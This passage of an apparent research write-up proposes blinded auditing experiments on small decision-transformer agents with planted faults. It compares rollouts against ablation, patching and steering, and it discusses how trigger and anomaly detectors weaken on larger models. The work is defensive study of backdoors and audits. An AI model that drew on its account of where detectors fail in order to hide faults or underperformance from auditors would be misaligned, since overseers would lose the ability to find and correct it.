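Auditors should not know which agents have planted faults or how many do. One group would use only rollouts, with any starting positions and requested returns it chose, and the other would also have ablation, patching and steering. Both groups should have the same working hours and computing time. They should swap tools halfway through and continue with new agents, so that a difference in skill between the groups doesn't look like a difference between the tools. The researchers should run the test with and without access to the training recordings, since auditors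 might find some faults just by searching them.

Each auditor would give a probability that each agent has a fault. Taylor and colleagues required at least 90% for every underperforming model and no more than 50% for every benign one, along with understandable evidence for each accusation. In a gridworld, the referee can check an accusation directly. The auditor names the unwanted action, a starting position and a requested return, and the referee runs the agent to see whether it takes that action.

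Suppose auditors using rollouts alone find 12 of the 30 agents with planted faults, and auditors with the internal tools find 20. Ten agents are caught only with the internal tools and two only without them. If the tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With only three planted agents, a three-to-zero split in either direction would occur 25% of the time by chance. The number of clean controls matters too. If auditors accused none of 30 clean agents, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

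A second stage could test repairs. Auditors would submit a fix for each fault they found, and the referee would run the repaired agent from starting positions the auditors had not used. The group without internal access could restrict the requested returns or retrain the agent, while the group with access could also add a steering vector. The referee would count unwanted actions and arrivals at the goal to see whether the internal tools had produced better repairs. A separate group with only recorded data could show how much worse auditors do without a simulator.

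### From small agents to larger models

Small agents are useful for developing these methods because researchers can often check every version of a task and know what they planted, so they can recognise a wrong explanation. Some results also apply to larger models because they follow from the method or its data. Contrastive steering would have no signal at the fork in Poupart and colleagues' gridworld even with a larger policy, because the observation there is the same for both routes. A larger decision transformer trained on lucky gambles would still learn to gamble when a user requests the winning return.

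Häon and colleagues also showed that steering can affect models with billions of parameters, but they found new vectors for those models instead of carrying over a result from a small agent. The decoys that worked on a second version of MemoryDT are more direct evidence of transfer, though only between two similar small models.

Reese and colleagues report less encouraging evidence from models ranging from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. Detectors that looked for statistical anomalies in a model's weights worked best on small models, especially when other models were available for comparison, but were much less effective on large ones, where the signs of a trigger were too faint. Methods that worked backwards to find the trigger remained more effective as models grew, but needed more computing. Adapting a method from one field to another, such as from images to language, also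 took substantial work. These detectors don't use patching or steering, so the results are only indirect evidence about those techniques.

Language-model studies give more direct reasons for doubt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching in opposite directions could rank attention heads less consistently in a larger version of GPT-2. Li and colleagues found that steering had larger effects on safety in larger models. Training can matter as well as size. In Sheshadri and colleagues' main tests, which used a single base model, tools that worked well after one kind of training often failed after another. A tool that finds faults in small decision transformers might therefore fail on another agent of the same size if the fault arose differently.

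How well a result transfers also depends on what it is about. A claim about a particular component, such as head 1, may fail even when the same agent is retrained. Detection rates are likely to change in larger models, which have more places where a cause could be hidden or duplicated. Failures like the one at the fork should carry over more reliably, because their explanation doesn't depend on model size.

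Researchers could test whether the method works on larger models by training agents with one, three, six and twelve layers on the same recordings, with the same planted faults. They would use the results from smaller agents to predict the detection rate at each larger size before measuring it. A steady rate would be some evidence that the method would work on a slightly larger model, while a falling rate would show where it becomes unreliable. An auditor of a much larger model should plant faults in a model of that size and measure the detection rate again.
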